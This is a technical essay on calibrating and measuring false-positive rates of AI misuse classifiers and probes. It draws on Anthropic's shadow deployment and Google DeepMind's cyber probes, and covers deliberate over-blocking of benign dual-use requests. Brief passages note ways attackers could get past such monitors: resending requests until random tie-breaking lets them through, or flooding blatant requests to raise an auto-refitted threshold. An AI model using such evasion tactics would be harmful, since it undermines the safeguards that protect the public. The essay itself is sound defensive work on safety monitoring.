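An even chance of exceeding the target is too high for an operator who has promised customers a rate of at most 0.01%. The operator can choose a higher threshold and calculate the chance that it is still too low. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a procedure for this, called an umbrella algorithm, that works with any detector that produces scores. The Neyman-Pearson approach to hypothesis testing limits one type of error and minimizes the other within that limit.

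They first showed why the usual approach fails. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 negative cases, and for each one chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-positive rate within 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and averages the rates measured on each, did no better.

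To see how the umbrella algorithm works, let α be the target rate and let q be the score that exactly a share α of benign requests exceed. A threshold's true rate is above α only if the threshold is below q. When the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, this happens only if fewer than k calibration scores are above q. Each score is above q with probability α, so the chance of a true rate above the target is

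P(FPR(τ) > α) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

The operator picks an acceptable risk δ, such as 5%, and takes the largest k for which this sum is at most δ. (Tong and colleagues count ranks from the lowest score up, but the rule is the same.) For α at 0.01% and δ at 5%:

| Benign requests (n) | Rank of the threshold (k) | Average true rate | Chance it exceeds 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
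| 30,000 | 1 | 0.0033% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.0050% | 2.9% |
| 160,000 | 10 | 0.0063% | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 0.0084% | 4.6% |

The safety margin reduces detection. With 30,000 benign requests, the true false-positive rate averages only a third of what the operator was willing to accept, so the threshold is higher than necessary and the detector misses some misuse it could have caught. With a million requests, the average is much closer to the target. If a detector catches much less misuse at a false-positive rate of 0.003% than at 0.01%, more benign data helps the operator catch more misuse.

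The procedure gives no threshold with fewer than 29,956 requests, because even the highest calibration score meets the condition only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. The rule of three comes from the same calculation. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which lets a classifier decline to decide on some cases, gives the same minimum for each class.

No other rule can do better without an assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Slightly more than 0.01% of benign requests, perhaps questions from toxicologists, might score higher than all the others. A sample of fewer than 29,956 requests would then have a more than 5% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the operator can't know how high these requests score, so any threshold might be too low and the only safe choice would be to flag nothing.

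An operator with 10,000 benign requests can relax either the target false-positive rate or the confidence level. Setting the threshold at the highest score lets the operator claim a false-positive rate of at most 0.03% with 95% confidence, or at most 0.01% with 63% confidence. The operator can also assume that the tail of the score distribution has a particular mathematical form and extrapolate past the highest score. Cisco's software extrapolates with a straight line through the two most extreme points, but Berlin advises collecting more benign data instead.

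A third of the data is enough for a weaker guarantee. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier, sets the threshold at the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ counted from the lowest. If that rank is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing. For a target of 0.01%, a finite threshold requires at least 9,999 requests. This rule keeps the false-positive rate within the target only on average over calibration sets. With 9,999 requests, the threshold is the highest score, and the true false-positive rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.01% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.03%.

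### Tied scores and gaps between scores

All of this assumes that no two requests have the same score. When many do, the operator has to flag all of them or none. Berlin gives the example of 24 legitimate transactions that share the highest score among the 59,706. Lowering the threshold past that score takes the false-positive rate from zero straight to 0.0402%, four times the target. (These ties can't have been present in the results above, where the calibration data had a rate of 0.0100% at the same target. The example may come from a different run or a different detector.)

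When scores tie, it also matters whether the detector flags scores equal to the threshold. If it flags only scores above the threshold, the conservative rule still works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, in general, the Beta distribution becomes a bound and ties can only lower the true false-positive rate. If the detector also flags scores equal to the threshold, it flags the whole tied group and the guarantee fails.

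Ties are common when a language model writes its score as text. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o only 10. For Claude, a threshold tuned to a 1% false-positive rate on one set of emails produced a 4.0% rate on another. A rank-based rule lowered this to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of phishing and spam that Claude caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the same change cut detection from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the next available threshold had a false-positive rate of only 0.1%.

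The problem gets worse at stricter false-positive targets. At 0.1%, Claude's detection rate fell to 4.0%, while a small fine-tuned classifier with 1,176 different scores still caught 96.8%. Bista and colleagues had 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration, too few for even the average guarantee at 0.01%.

They tried two remedies. First, they broke ties at random, so that the detector flagged only some of the emails whose scores were at the threshold. This raised GPT-4o's detection to 80.0% at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, but 17.2% of its decisions then depended on a random draw. This is a poor fit for a misuse detector, since an attacker could resend a blocked request until it passed. Second, they averaged the scores from three runs of the model with some randomness in its answers. This increased the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the false-positive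 rate near 0.5% in both cases.

Activation probes and fine-tuned classifiers rarely have this problem in the middle of their range, but their scores can bunch near 1. Berlin chose logistic regression for his test partly because a more complex classifier's scores reached this limit at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Using the score before it is mapped to the range from 0 to 1 often avoids the problem.

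Where scores are far apart, the operator has to choose a threshold in the gap. In the credit-card test, the raw threshold was 0.0207 for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 0.9993 for a rate of 0.01%, with only about 50 legitimate calibration transactions between them. Cisco's method interpolates between neighbouring scores. This is harmless, because the true rate anywhere in a gap is between the true rates at its ends, but it doesn't show where in the gap other benign requests would fall.

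### Separate requests for choosing and checking

The number of flags in the calibration set can't confirm that a threshold is right. An operator who sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score will always find nine higher scores, however good the detector is. The Beta distribution describes the likely true rate only if its assumptions hold, and the operator needs new requests to test them.

Setting the threshold this way assumes that the detector was finished before anyone scored the calibration set. If the detector trained on the same benign requests, it will have learned to give them low scores. The threshold will then be too low, and the false-positive rate on new requests will be too high. *A Few Large Shifts* uses separate sets of benign data to train the detector, convert its outputs to a common scale, and set the threshold. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the detector before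 calibrating it on new legitimate examples, and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt.

Choosing between detectors on the calibration set also breaks the guarantee. Suppose an operator has ten versions that catch equal shares of misuse at any given false-positive rate, sets each one's threshold at the highest of 30,000 benign scores, and keeps the version that catches the most misuse. That will be the version with the highest true false-positive rate. Each version has a 5% chance of a true rate above 0.01%, but if their errors are independent, the chosen version has a 40% chance.

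Published studies of detectors often follow the right order but use far too little data for a low target. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, set its threshold on 192 legitimate replies and counted false alerts on another 192. A single alert in such a set is a rate of 0.5%. The requests used for checking should also resemble the traffic the detector will face. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% rate on 200 curated prompts, but one detector flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model.

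For a target false-positive rate of 0.01%, choosing a threshold and testing it once can take nearly 300,000 benign requests. An operator might set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100,000 benign scores, then test it on another 194,400 benign requests, allowing at most 12 flags. If all the assumptions hold, the threshold will pass about three times in four. If it fails and the operator raises it in response, the test requests have become calibration data, so confirming the new threshold takes another set.

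## A month of Claude traffic: measuring the rate when requests are unlabelled

Live traffic can supply the hundreds of thousands of requests needed to measure a target rate of 0.01%, but those requests are unlabelled. In a shadow deployment, an operator runs a detector on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic did this for a month with its second generation of Constitutional Classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the system flagged 0.05% of queries. This flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be, but someone has to review the flagged requests to find the false-positive rate itself.

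### The shadow run

The run lasted from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used the cascade described earlier, a linear probe followed by a fine-tuned classifier. The final score of an escalated exchange was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 (5.5%) to the classifier, and the system flagged about 500.

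Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.05% a flag rate in one place and a refusal rate in others, and define it as the share of queries refused. A detector in shadow deployment refuses nothing, so the figure is presumably the share the system would have refused. The period is also slightly unclear, because they describe a month of shadow deployment in the text but attribute the production refusal rates to the first week after deployment in a chart caption in the appendix.

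The paper does not give the number of queries or an interval for the rate. With a million independent queries, the 95% margin would be about ±9% of the rate, which is good enough for most purposes. The paper's comparison table lists the rate as 0.050%, but justifying the last digit would take a margin of ±1%, or about 80 million independent queries. Anthropic may well have had that many.

The improvement over the first generation is harder to judge. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the older figure was an increase in refused conversations, while the new one is a share of queries. The comparison also depends on thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design with higher thresholds, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that.

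### From WildChat to production traffic

The same paper shows how far a rate can move between two populations. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several systems on WildChat, whose conversations are with ChatGPT, and then reported how much Claude traffic each system refused:

| System | Threshold setting | Model guarded | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 0.1% of WildChat | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
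| Exchange classifier (reads input and reply together) | 0.1% of WildChat | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone at 0.1% of WildChat | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Not stated | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison. Both systems had the same setting on WildChat, and both refused less production traffic than that setting would suggest, one by a factor of 1.4 and the other by 2.6. An operator therefore could not measure this ratio for one detector and apply it to another. However, the two systems guarded different models, so some of the difference in ratio may come from the traffic.

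The cascade's second stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran on every exchange, but it runs only on those the first stage escalates, so the whole cascade would flag at most 0.1%. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in internal red-teaming data, and that stage escalated about 10% of traffic. This filtering could account for some of the fall to 0.036%.

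The production system's 0.050% has no corresponding WildChat figure. In earlier experiments, Anthropic set combinations of a probe and a classifier to a rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but the probe ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4. The production system's rate could be higher than the cascade's because of a lower threshold, different users, more misuse caught or more mistakes.

Chance in the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the exchange classifier's low rate. If Anthropic had used only 10,000 WildChat conversations and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the true WildChat rate would have less than a 1% chance of being as low as 0.038%. The shift more likely comes from differences in the requests, or in how the two rates count them. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe flagged more benign scientific requests than a separate classifier did, even though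 both had a WildChat rate of 0.1%.

Here the shift lowered the false-positive rate, which did not harm users. But an operator willing to refuse 0.1% of production traffic could have used a lower threshold and caught more misuse. For other detectors the shift has raised the false-positive rate, as it did between the curated prompts and real users' prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues compared.

### Flag rate and false-positive rate

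Every flagged request is either misuse or benign. With π, d and f again standing for the share of misuse, the detection rate and the false-positive rate,

flag rate = πd + (1 − π)f.

Solving for the false-positive rate gives

f = (flag rate − πd) / (1 − π).

The flag rate is a weighted average of d and f, so it lies between them. Any useful detector flags misuse more often than benign requests, so the false-positive rate cannot be higher than the flag rate. Sampling error aside, Anthropic's system therefore had a false-positive rate of at most 0.05% that month.

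How far below 0.05% it was depends on how much misuse the system flagged. For a detection rate of 90%:

| Misuses per million queries | Correct flags | False flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.050% |
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 0.049% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% |
| 300 | 270 | 230 | 0.023% |
| 444 | 400 | 100 | 0.010% |

The system would have needed about 400 correct flags per million queries to meet a target of 0.01%. That seems high for a detector aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a few persistent attackers can send many requests. In Anthropic's own test of the production system, red-teamers (people paid to look for ways past the safeguards) made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours. If the month's traffic was 100 million queries, about 40,000 flagged attempts, a fifth of that number of attempts, would have added 0.04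 percentage points to the flag rate.

Anthropic's post nevertheless gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. That figure is right only if almost none of the flags were correct, or if someone reviewed them and removed the misuse. The paper describes no such review.

The same identity complicates comparisons over time. If the flag rate rises from 0.036% to 0.050%, the detector flags 140 more requests per million. The extra flags could all be false positives or all be attacks that the previous version missed. The flag rate can also stay constant while false positives rise, if a drop in misuse offsets them.

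The upper bound does let the operator choose a threshold without labels. Tong and colleagues' rule sets the threshold at the 84th-highest of a million benign scores to keep the false-positive rate within 0.01% with 95% confidence. Applied to a million unlabelled requests, the same rule limits the flag rate, and therefore the false-positive rate. But the resulting threshold is higher than necessary. If 50 of the 83 requests above it are misuse, only 33 are benign, and the false-positive rate is about 0.003%.

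Refitting such a threshold automatically would be risky. An attacker who sent a hundred blatant requests per million could fill every place above the threshold and push it up, which would let subtler misuse pass. An operator who uses unlabelled traffic should at least look at the highest-scoring requests before moving the threshold.

### Reviewing only the flagged requests

Every false positive is a flagged request, so a reviewer can find them all without reading the rest of the traffic. If a detector flags 0.01% of a million requests, only 100 need labels. The other 999,900 affect only the denominator of the false-positive rate, which is the number of benign requests. If at most 1% of traffic is misuse, dividing by all requests instead understates the rate by at most 1% of its value.

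This removes most of the labelling work described earlier, although the sample has to be just as large. The sample also comes from the traffic the detector actually runs on, which a curated benign dataset can only approximate.

With heavier traffic, the operator can review a random sample of the flags. Suppose a detector flags 50,000 of 100 million requests, a rate of 0.05%. A reviewer reads 400 of the flags and finds that 240, or 60%, are benign. The 95% margin on that share is about ±4.8 percentage points, so the estimated false-positive rate is

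0.05% × 0.60 = 0.030%, plus or minus 0.0024%.

A conventional test would need about 2 million labelled benign requests to reach the same precision.

The operator can also use the review to choose a higher threshold, if it recorded the scores. Every request that a higher threshold would flag was also flagged at the current one, so it has already been reviewed. Suppose that a million requests produce 500 flags and a reviewer finds 300 of them benign. To lower the false-positive rate to about 0.01%, the operator can raise the threshold to the 100th-highest score among those 300. Choosing the threshold this way gives the false-positive rate a relative standard error of about 10%, as for any threshold set at the 100th-highest benign score. Lowering the threshold is harder because it would flag requests that nobody has reviewed.

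Reviewing flagged requests does not show what fraction of misuse the detector catches, because the misuse it missed is in the unflagged traffic. If there are ten missed cases per million requests, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests will contain none of them 99% of the time. Operators need attack data to estimate the detection rate.

Shadow deployment makes review easier because the model finishes its reply and the reviewer can judge the whole exchange. A detector that acts on its decisions cuts off the reply, so the reviewer sees only the request and perhaps a few sentences of the reply.

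The operator must also be allowed to keep the requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of all traffic to models of that class, partly to help identify false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, announces a system in which business customers store the data themselves and by default carry out any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention. Flags that the operator cannot review make the estimate less certain. If 30 of 100 flags are unavailable and 40 of the other 70 are false, the total number of false positives could be anywhere from 40 to 70. Business customers' requests differ from other people's, so the missing flags may not resemble the rest.

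### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Write s for the true share of flags that are false positives. Suppose that the reviewer calls a benign request misuse with probability a, and calls a misuse benign with probability b. The share of flags that the reviewer reports as false positives is on average

reported share = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b.

Suppose the detector flags 100 of a million requests, a is 10% and b is 20%. If 80 of the flags are false positives, the reviewer labels 72 of them correctly and mislabels 4 of the 20 misuses as benign. The estimate is then 76 per million, close to the true 80. If only 20 of the flags are false positives, the reviewer labels 18 of them correctly but mislabels 16 of the 80 misuses as benign. The estimate is then 34 per million, which is 70% too high. Mislabelling misuse as benign therefore inflates the estimate most when most flags are correct.

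An operator who knows both error rates can undo the bias:

s = (reported share − b) / (1 − a − b).

In the second case this gives (0.34 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.20, as it should. Dividing by 0.70 increases the sampling error. The 95% range for the number of false positives in this case is about 7 to 33.

The operator also has to estimate a and b, perhaps by having a panel of specialists settle some cases and comparing the reviewer's labels with theirs. If the reviewer called benign 10 of 50 cases the panel settled as misuse, the Clopper-Pearson interval for b is about 10% to 34%. The corrected estimate is 30 false positives at the low end of that interval and almost zero at the high end. In this example, settling more cases would help more than collecting another month of traffic, because uncertainty about the reviewer is a bigger problem than the number of flags.

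Reviewers may also tend to agree with a detector if they know it flagged everything they see. To counter this, the operator can mix in unflagged requests without marking them. In a cascade, exchanges that the first stage escalated and the second stage cleared are a good source, because they look suspicious enough that reviewers have to judge each case themselves.

Some disagreements come from the policy and not from carelessness. In a post about Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

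- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which they should also block for now, even though professionals do this work every day.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, many of which they should allow, although they still block a large fraction.
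- Benign uses, such as debugging, which they should allow.

The blocks in the third category are largely deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through.

Whether such a block counts as a false positive depends on the definition. In one place, Anthropic defines false positives as flags on benign content. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report on the model, defines them as flags on uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Suppose a reviewer sorts 100 flags from a million requests and finds 30 in the first two categories, 45 low-risk dual uses and 25 benign uses. The false-positive rate is 0.0025% if only benign uses count, and 0.0070% if low-risk dual uses count too. A larger sample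 would not settle which rate is right, so the operator has to write down the rule before the review starts.

### Many flags from one account

All of these calculations treat requests as independent, but live traffic is repetitive. One company may send the same template thousands of times with a different document in it. If the template contains a harmless phrase that triggers the detector, every one of those requests can be a false positive.

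The usual measure of how much information such repetition costs is the design effect. Suppose that each account sends m requests, and let r be the correlation between the flags on two requests from the same account. If the variance of a single flag is v, the number of flags from one account has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv[1 + (m − 1)r].

Independent requests would have variance mv, so dependence multiplies the variance by

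design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For a million requests at a rate of 0.01%:

| Requests per account (m) | Correlation (r) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 513,000 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 95,000 | 32% |
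| 200 | 0.05 | 10.95 | 91,000 | 33% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 10,000 | 100% |

When flags are rare, r is almost exactly the chance that a second request from an account is flagged, given that the first one was. For example, if r is 0.05 and the average request has a 0.01% chance of being flagged, an account with one flagged request has about a 5% chance of a flag on each of its other requests. In the watermark study by Aremu and colleagues, where 500 texts from 100 prompts gave about as much information as 290 independent ones, r was about 0.18.

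Several features of current systems make flags cluster. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged request passes to a less capable model. If the user switches back while the flagged request is still in the conversation, that request may trigger the safeguards again. The checks also read stored memory, files and search results, so one harmless file could get every request that uses it flagged. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes account-level safety checks for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and a plan to move to request-level checks in most cases. When a decision applies to a whole account, counting the account's requests separately adds practically no information about the error rate.

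Accounts differ greatly in size, so a single value of m is seldom realistic. With rare flags, the operator can estimate the design effect from the flags themselves. If account i has cᵢ false positives, it is approximately

design effect ≈ Σcᵢ² / Σcᵢ.

Suppose that a million requests produce 100 false positives, of which 60 come from 60 different accounts and 40 come from one account. The sum of the squared per-account counts is 60 + 1,600 = 1,660, and dividing by the 100 false positives gives a design effect of 16.6. The 100 false positives therefore give about as much information as 6 independent ones, and the relative standard error is 41% instead of 10%.

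Resampling by account gives an interval without any formula for the correlation:

1. List every account in the sample, including the ones with no flags.
2. Draw the same number of accounts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Keep all the requests of each drawn account, and compute the false-positive rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

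In the example, the account with 40 false positives is missing from about 37% of the draws and appears at least twice in about 26%. The interval runs from roughly 0.005% to 0.019%. If the operator treated the requests as independent and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval, it would run from 0.008% to 0.012%, wrongly implying that the rate is known to within about 20%.

Resampling cannot reflect kinds of account that are missing from the sample. If one such heavy account turns up per million requests on average, about 37% of samples of a million requests would contain none. In those samples, the operator would see about 60 false positives, and the interval would run from about 0.0045% to 0.0075%, which excludes the true rate of 0.01%. A longer shadow run may add little unless it brings in new accounts.

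Resampling by account can also miss repetition across accounts. A popular app can send one template from thousands of accounts, and a jailbreak prompt can spread among users who have never met. Grouping near-identical prompts and resampling the groups would handle this. If repetition is common both within and across accounts, the operator can merge accounts that share a template and resample the merged groups.

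The number of affected accounts is worth reporting alongside the rate. In the example, 61 accounts had at least one false positive. Fixing the false positives from a single template would cut the rate by 40% but help only one of those accounts. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many accounts produced the flags in their shadow run, so the uncertainty in their 0.05% could be considerably larger than an estimate based on the number of queries.

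### Flag rates published later in 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% rate, because the new safeguards covered much broader areas, including most of biology and chemistry, and a session can contain many requests.

The number of requests in a session matters a great deal. If each request has an independent chance p of triggering the safeguards, a session of m requests triggers them with probability

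1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If flags were independent, a session rate of 5% would imply a per-request rate p of about 0.5% with 10 requests per session and 0.05% with 100. But flags within a session are not independent, and the announcement gives no average session length, so a reader cannot convert the 5% into a rate per request.

Later announcements give relative changes. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic said its safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, apparently because of the same improvement. The August figure describes a change in the flag rate, while the September figure describes a change in the false-positive rate for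 one kind of request. The two would match only if almost every biology flag had been on a benign question of that kind, or if all kinds of flags had fallen by the same proportion.

The September announcement also says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Allowing requests that the old policy blocked on purpose lowers the flag rate, but it does not show that the detector has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The system card adds that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

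None of these percentages gives an absolute rate. An 85% reduction could take a rate from 1% to 0.15%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%. Anthropic's help page lists the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026 (biology, distillation and frontier model development) but gives no figures for them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the newer model, states only that the safeguards route many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models. Of the Anthropic figures discussed here, the 0.05% from the shadow run is the closest to a false-positive rate per request, but it is an upper estimate for one narrow policy in one month.

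## Google's cyber-misuse probes: long requests and small test sets

Live traffic mixes one-line questions with coding requests that include whole repositories, and a detector can have very different false-positive rates on the two. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of their probes flagged 1.12% of ordinary short requests and 82.14% of ordinary long ones. Their benign test sets are large enough to show a failure of that size, but most are far too small to measure a rate near 0.01%.

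### Four benign test sets and a weighted threshold

The study counts false positives on four sets of benign requests:

| Test set | Contents | Size | Weight in the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary | Coding prompts, including user traffic with personal data removed | 33,132 | 50 |
| Long ordinary | Coding prompts with GitHub repositories added, over 900,000 tokens on average | 812 | 50 |
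| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions, chosen and labelled by experts | about 149 | 2 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic conversations about security that never turn malicious | about 61 | 2 |

The paper doesn't state the last two sizes, but its percentages reveal them, as explained below.

For each probe, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of its error rates on separate validation data. Missed attacks had a weight of 5, and one extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The false-positive rate therefore depends on this trade-off, whereas an operator with a fixed target would set the false-positive rate first and accept the resulting detection rate.

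The error rates depend heavily on the weight given to missed attacks. The authors started with a weight of 1 but changed it because the probes missed so many attacks. With a weight of 1, their preferred probe had a false-positive rate of 0.21% on short ordinary requests, compared with 0.7% after the change, and 0.37% on long ones, compared with 1.23%. But it missed 16.71% of short attacks, compared with 8.58% after the change.

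They also tried hard limits on the false-positive rate, but found the results confusing because of sudden jumps. Such jumps are hard to avoid with sparse data. The validation data included only 202 long benign prompts, so each additional false positive raised the measured rate by half a percentage point. An operator who has promised a rate of 0.01% still needs a hard limit, because the weighted rule allows any false-positive rate if detection is high enough to offset it.

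### The same probes on short and long requests

The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from many tokens. An attention probe computes two numbers for each token j, a value vⱼ that measures how suspicious the token looks and a number sⱼ that determines its weight. It then takes a weighted average:

score = Σ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ).

The probe has several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and adds their scores. A MultiMax probe replaces the average in each head with the highest value at any token. The authors' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It builds on *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which defined a simpler version with plain averages.

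| Probe | Short ordinary | Long ordinary | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ten-token window (preferred) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 3.03% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 4.70% | 3.28% | 0.4% |
| Trained as attention, run as MultiMax | 1.88% | 43.97% | 17.45% | 70.49% | 0.0% |
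| Plain attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 87.88% |
| Attention, also trained on long requests | 0.6% | 1.17% | 7.04% | 4.92% | 1.34% |
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 99.13% |

The plain attention probe never flagged a long ordinary request, but it missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long requests. It takes a weighted average over tokens, so a short attack has less influence in a longer request. If an attack takes up 100 tokens and the probe gives each of them 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack has 94% of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens but 1.6% among 900,000. The linear probe doesn't weight tokens this way, and it missed almost every attack in a long request.

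Training the attention probe on long requests fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token windows gave similar results with training on short requests only.

The 82.14% false-positive rate also shows that the threshold was set badly. Under the study's weights, the 20-head MultiMax probe had a weighted error of 38%, while a threshold so high that the probe flagged nothing would have had an error of at most about 19%. The probe must have performed much better on the validation data. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because even 202 long benign prompts would have been enough to detect a rate near 82% if they had resembled the test prompts. For short requests, the study used only non-coding prompts in validation and only coding prompts in the test, to see how well thresholds hold up when the population changes.

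### Why the highest score grows with length

Suppose a detector flags a request if any of m positions has a score above the threshold, and each position of a benign request passes it with a small probability q. If the positions are independent, the calculation is the same as for the requests in a session:

FPR = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

For q at one in a million:

| Positions (m) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
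| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | 59% |

When mq is small, the false-positive rate is about mq, so it grows in proportion to the request's length, m. To keep the rate at 0.01% for requests of 900,000 positions, q would have to be about 1 in 9 billion.

An operator who calibrates on short requests would not anticipate this. If requests of 1,000 positions have a false-positive rate of 0.01%, q is one in 10 million, and requests of 900,000 positions have a rate of 8.6%. If one request in a thousand were that long, the overall rate would almost double.

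Real positions are not independent. Neighbouring tokens belong to the same function or paragraph, so high scores tend to come in clusters. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, measures this clustering with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. As *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) explains, the maximum of m dependent values grows like the maximum of θm independent ones, and values above a high level arrive in clusters of average size 1/θ. The formula then becomes approximately

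FPR ≈ 1 − (1 − q)^(θm).

If θ is 0.1 and q is still one in a million, the rate at 900,000 positions falls from 59% to 8.6%. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) makes the same point about physical loads, where assuming independence overstates the maximum.

Clustering lowers the rate on short requests too, so it doesn't remove the gap between short and long ones. With θ at 0.1, the rate is 0.01% at 1,000 positions and 860 times that on the long requests. If an operator sets the threshold to get a rate of 0.01% on short requests, the rate on the long ones will be 8.6% whatever θ is, as long as θ is the same for both. Only dependence across a whole request would help much. For example, length would make no difference if every position in a request had the same score.

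An operator also cannot infer θ from ordinary correlation between neighbouring scores. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) gives a class of correlated Gaussian sequences whose θ is exactly 1, because their highest values do not cluster. Counting clusters directly is safer. If 500 positions above the threshold form 50 separate clusters, θ is about 0.1.

### How averaging over windows helps

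Averaging over a window reduces the effect of a single extreme score. Suppose token scores are independent and normally distributed, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the benign mean. A single token exceeds it 2.3% of the time, so a detector that uses the highest token score would flag practically every request. The average of ten tokens has a standard deviation only 1/√10 as large, so the threshold is 6.3 of its own standard deviations above the mean, and a window exceeds it about once in 8 billion times. Even for a request with 900,000 windows, the false-positive rate is at most 0.011%.

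Correlation weakens this effect, because the design effect applies to tokens in a window just as it does to requests from one account. With ten tokens and a correlation of 0.5 between any two scores, the design effect is 5.5, and the average has 74% of the standard deviation of a single token. The threshold is only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about one window in 290 exceeds it, so a long request would almost certainly trigger the detector. Correlation therefore helps a detector that uses the highest token score, because it clusters the mistakes, but hurts one that averages over windows. Longer windows would reduce the noise further, but would also dilute short attacks.

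The results from Gemini fit the model of a maximum in direction, though not in detail. According to the formula, the ratio

ln(1 − long rate) / ln(1 − short rate)

should equal the ratio of the two lengths. It is about 153 for the 20-head MultiMax probe, 27 for the 10-head version and 1.8 for the preferred probe. The paper gives no average length for short benign prompts, but if it were around 1,000 tokens, the ratio should be about 900.

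The figures are probably lower because some false positives depend on the subject of a request rather than on chance spikes. Suppose the 20-head probe flagged 0.93% of short requests because of their subject and another 0.19% because of a spike at some position. Giving only the spikes 900 times as many chances to occur would produce the observed 82%. Likewise, most of the preferred probe's mistakes on short requests probably come from their subjects. Better training data might prevent these mistakes, but shorter prompts would not.

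### Length effects in other detectors

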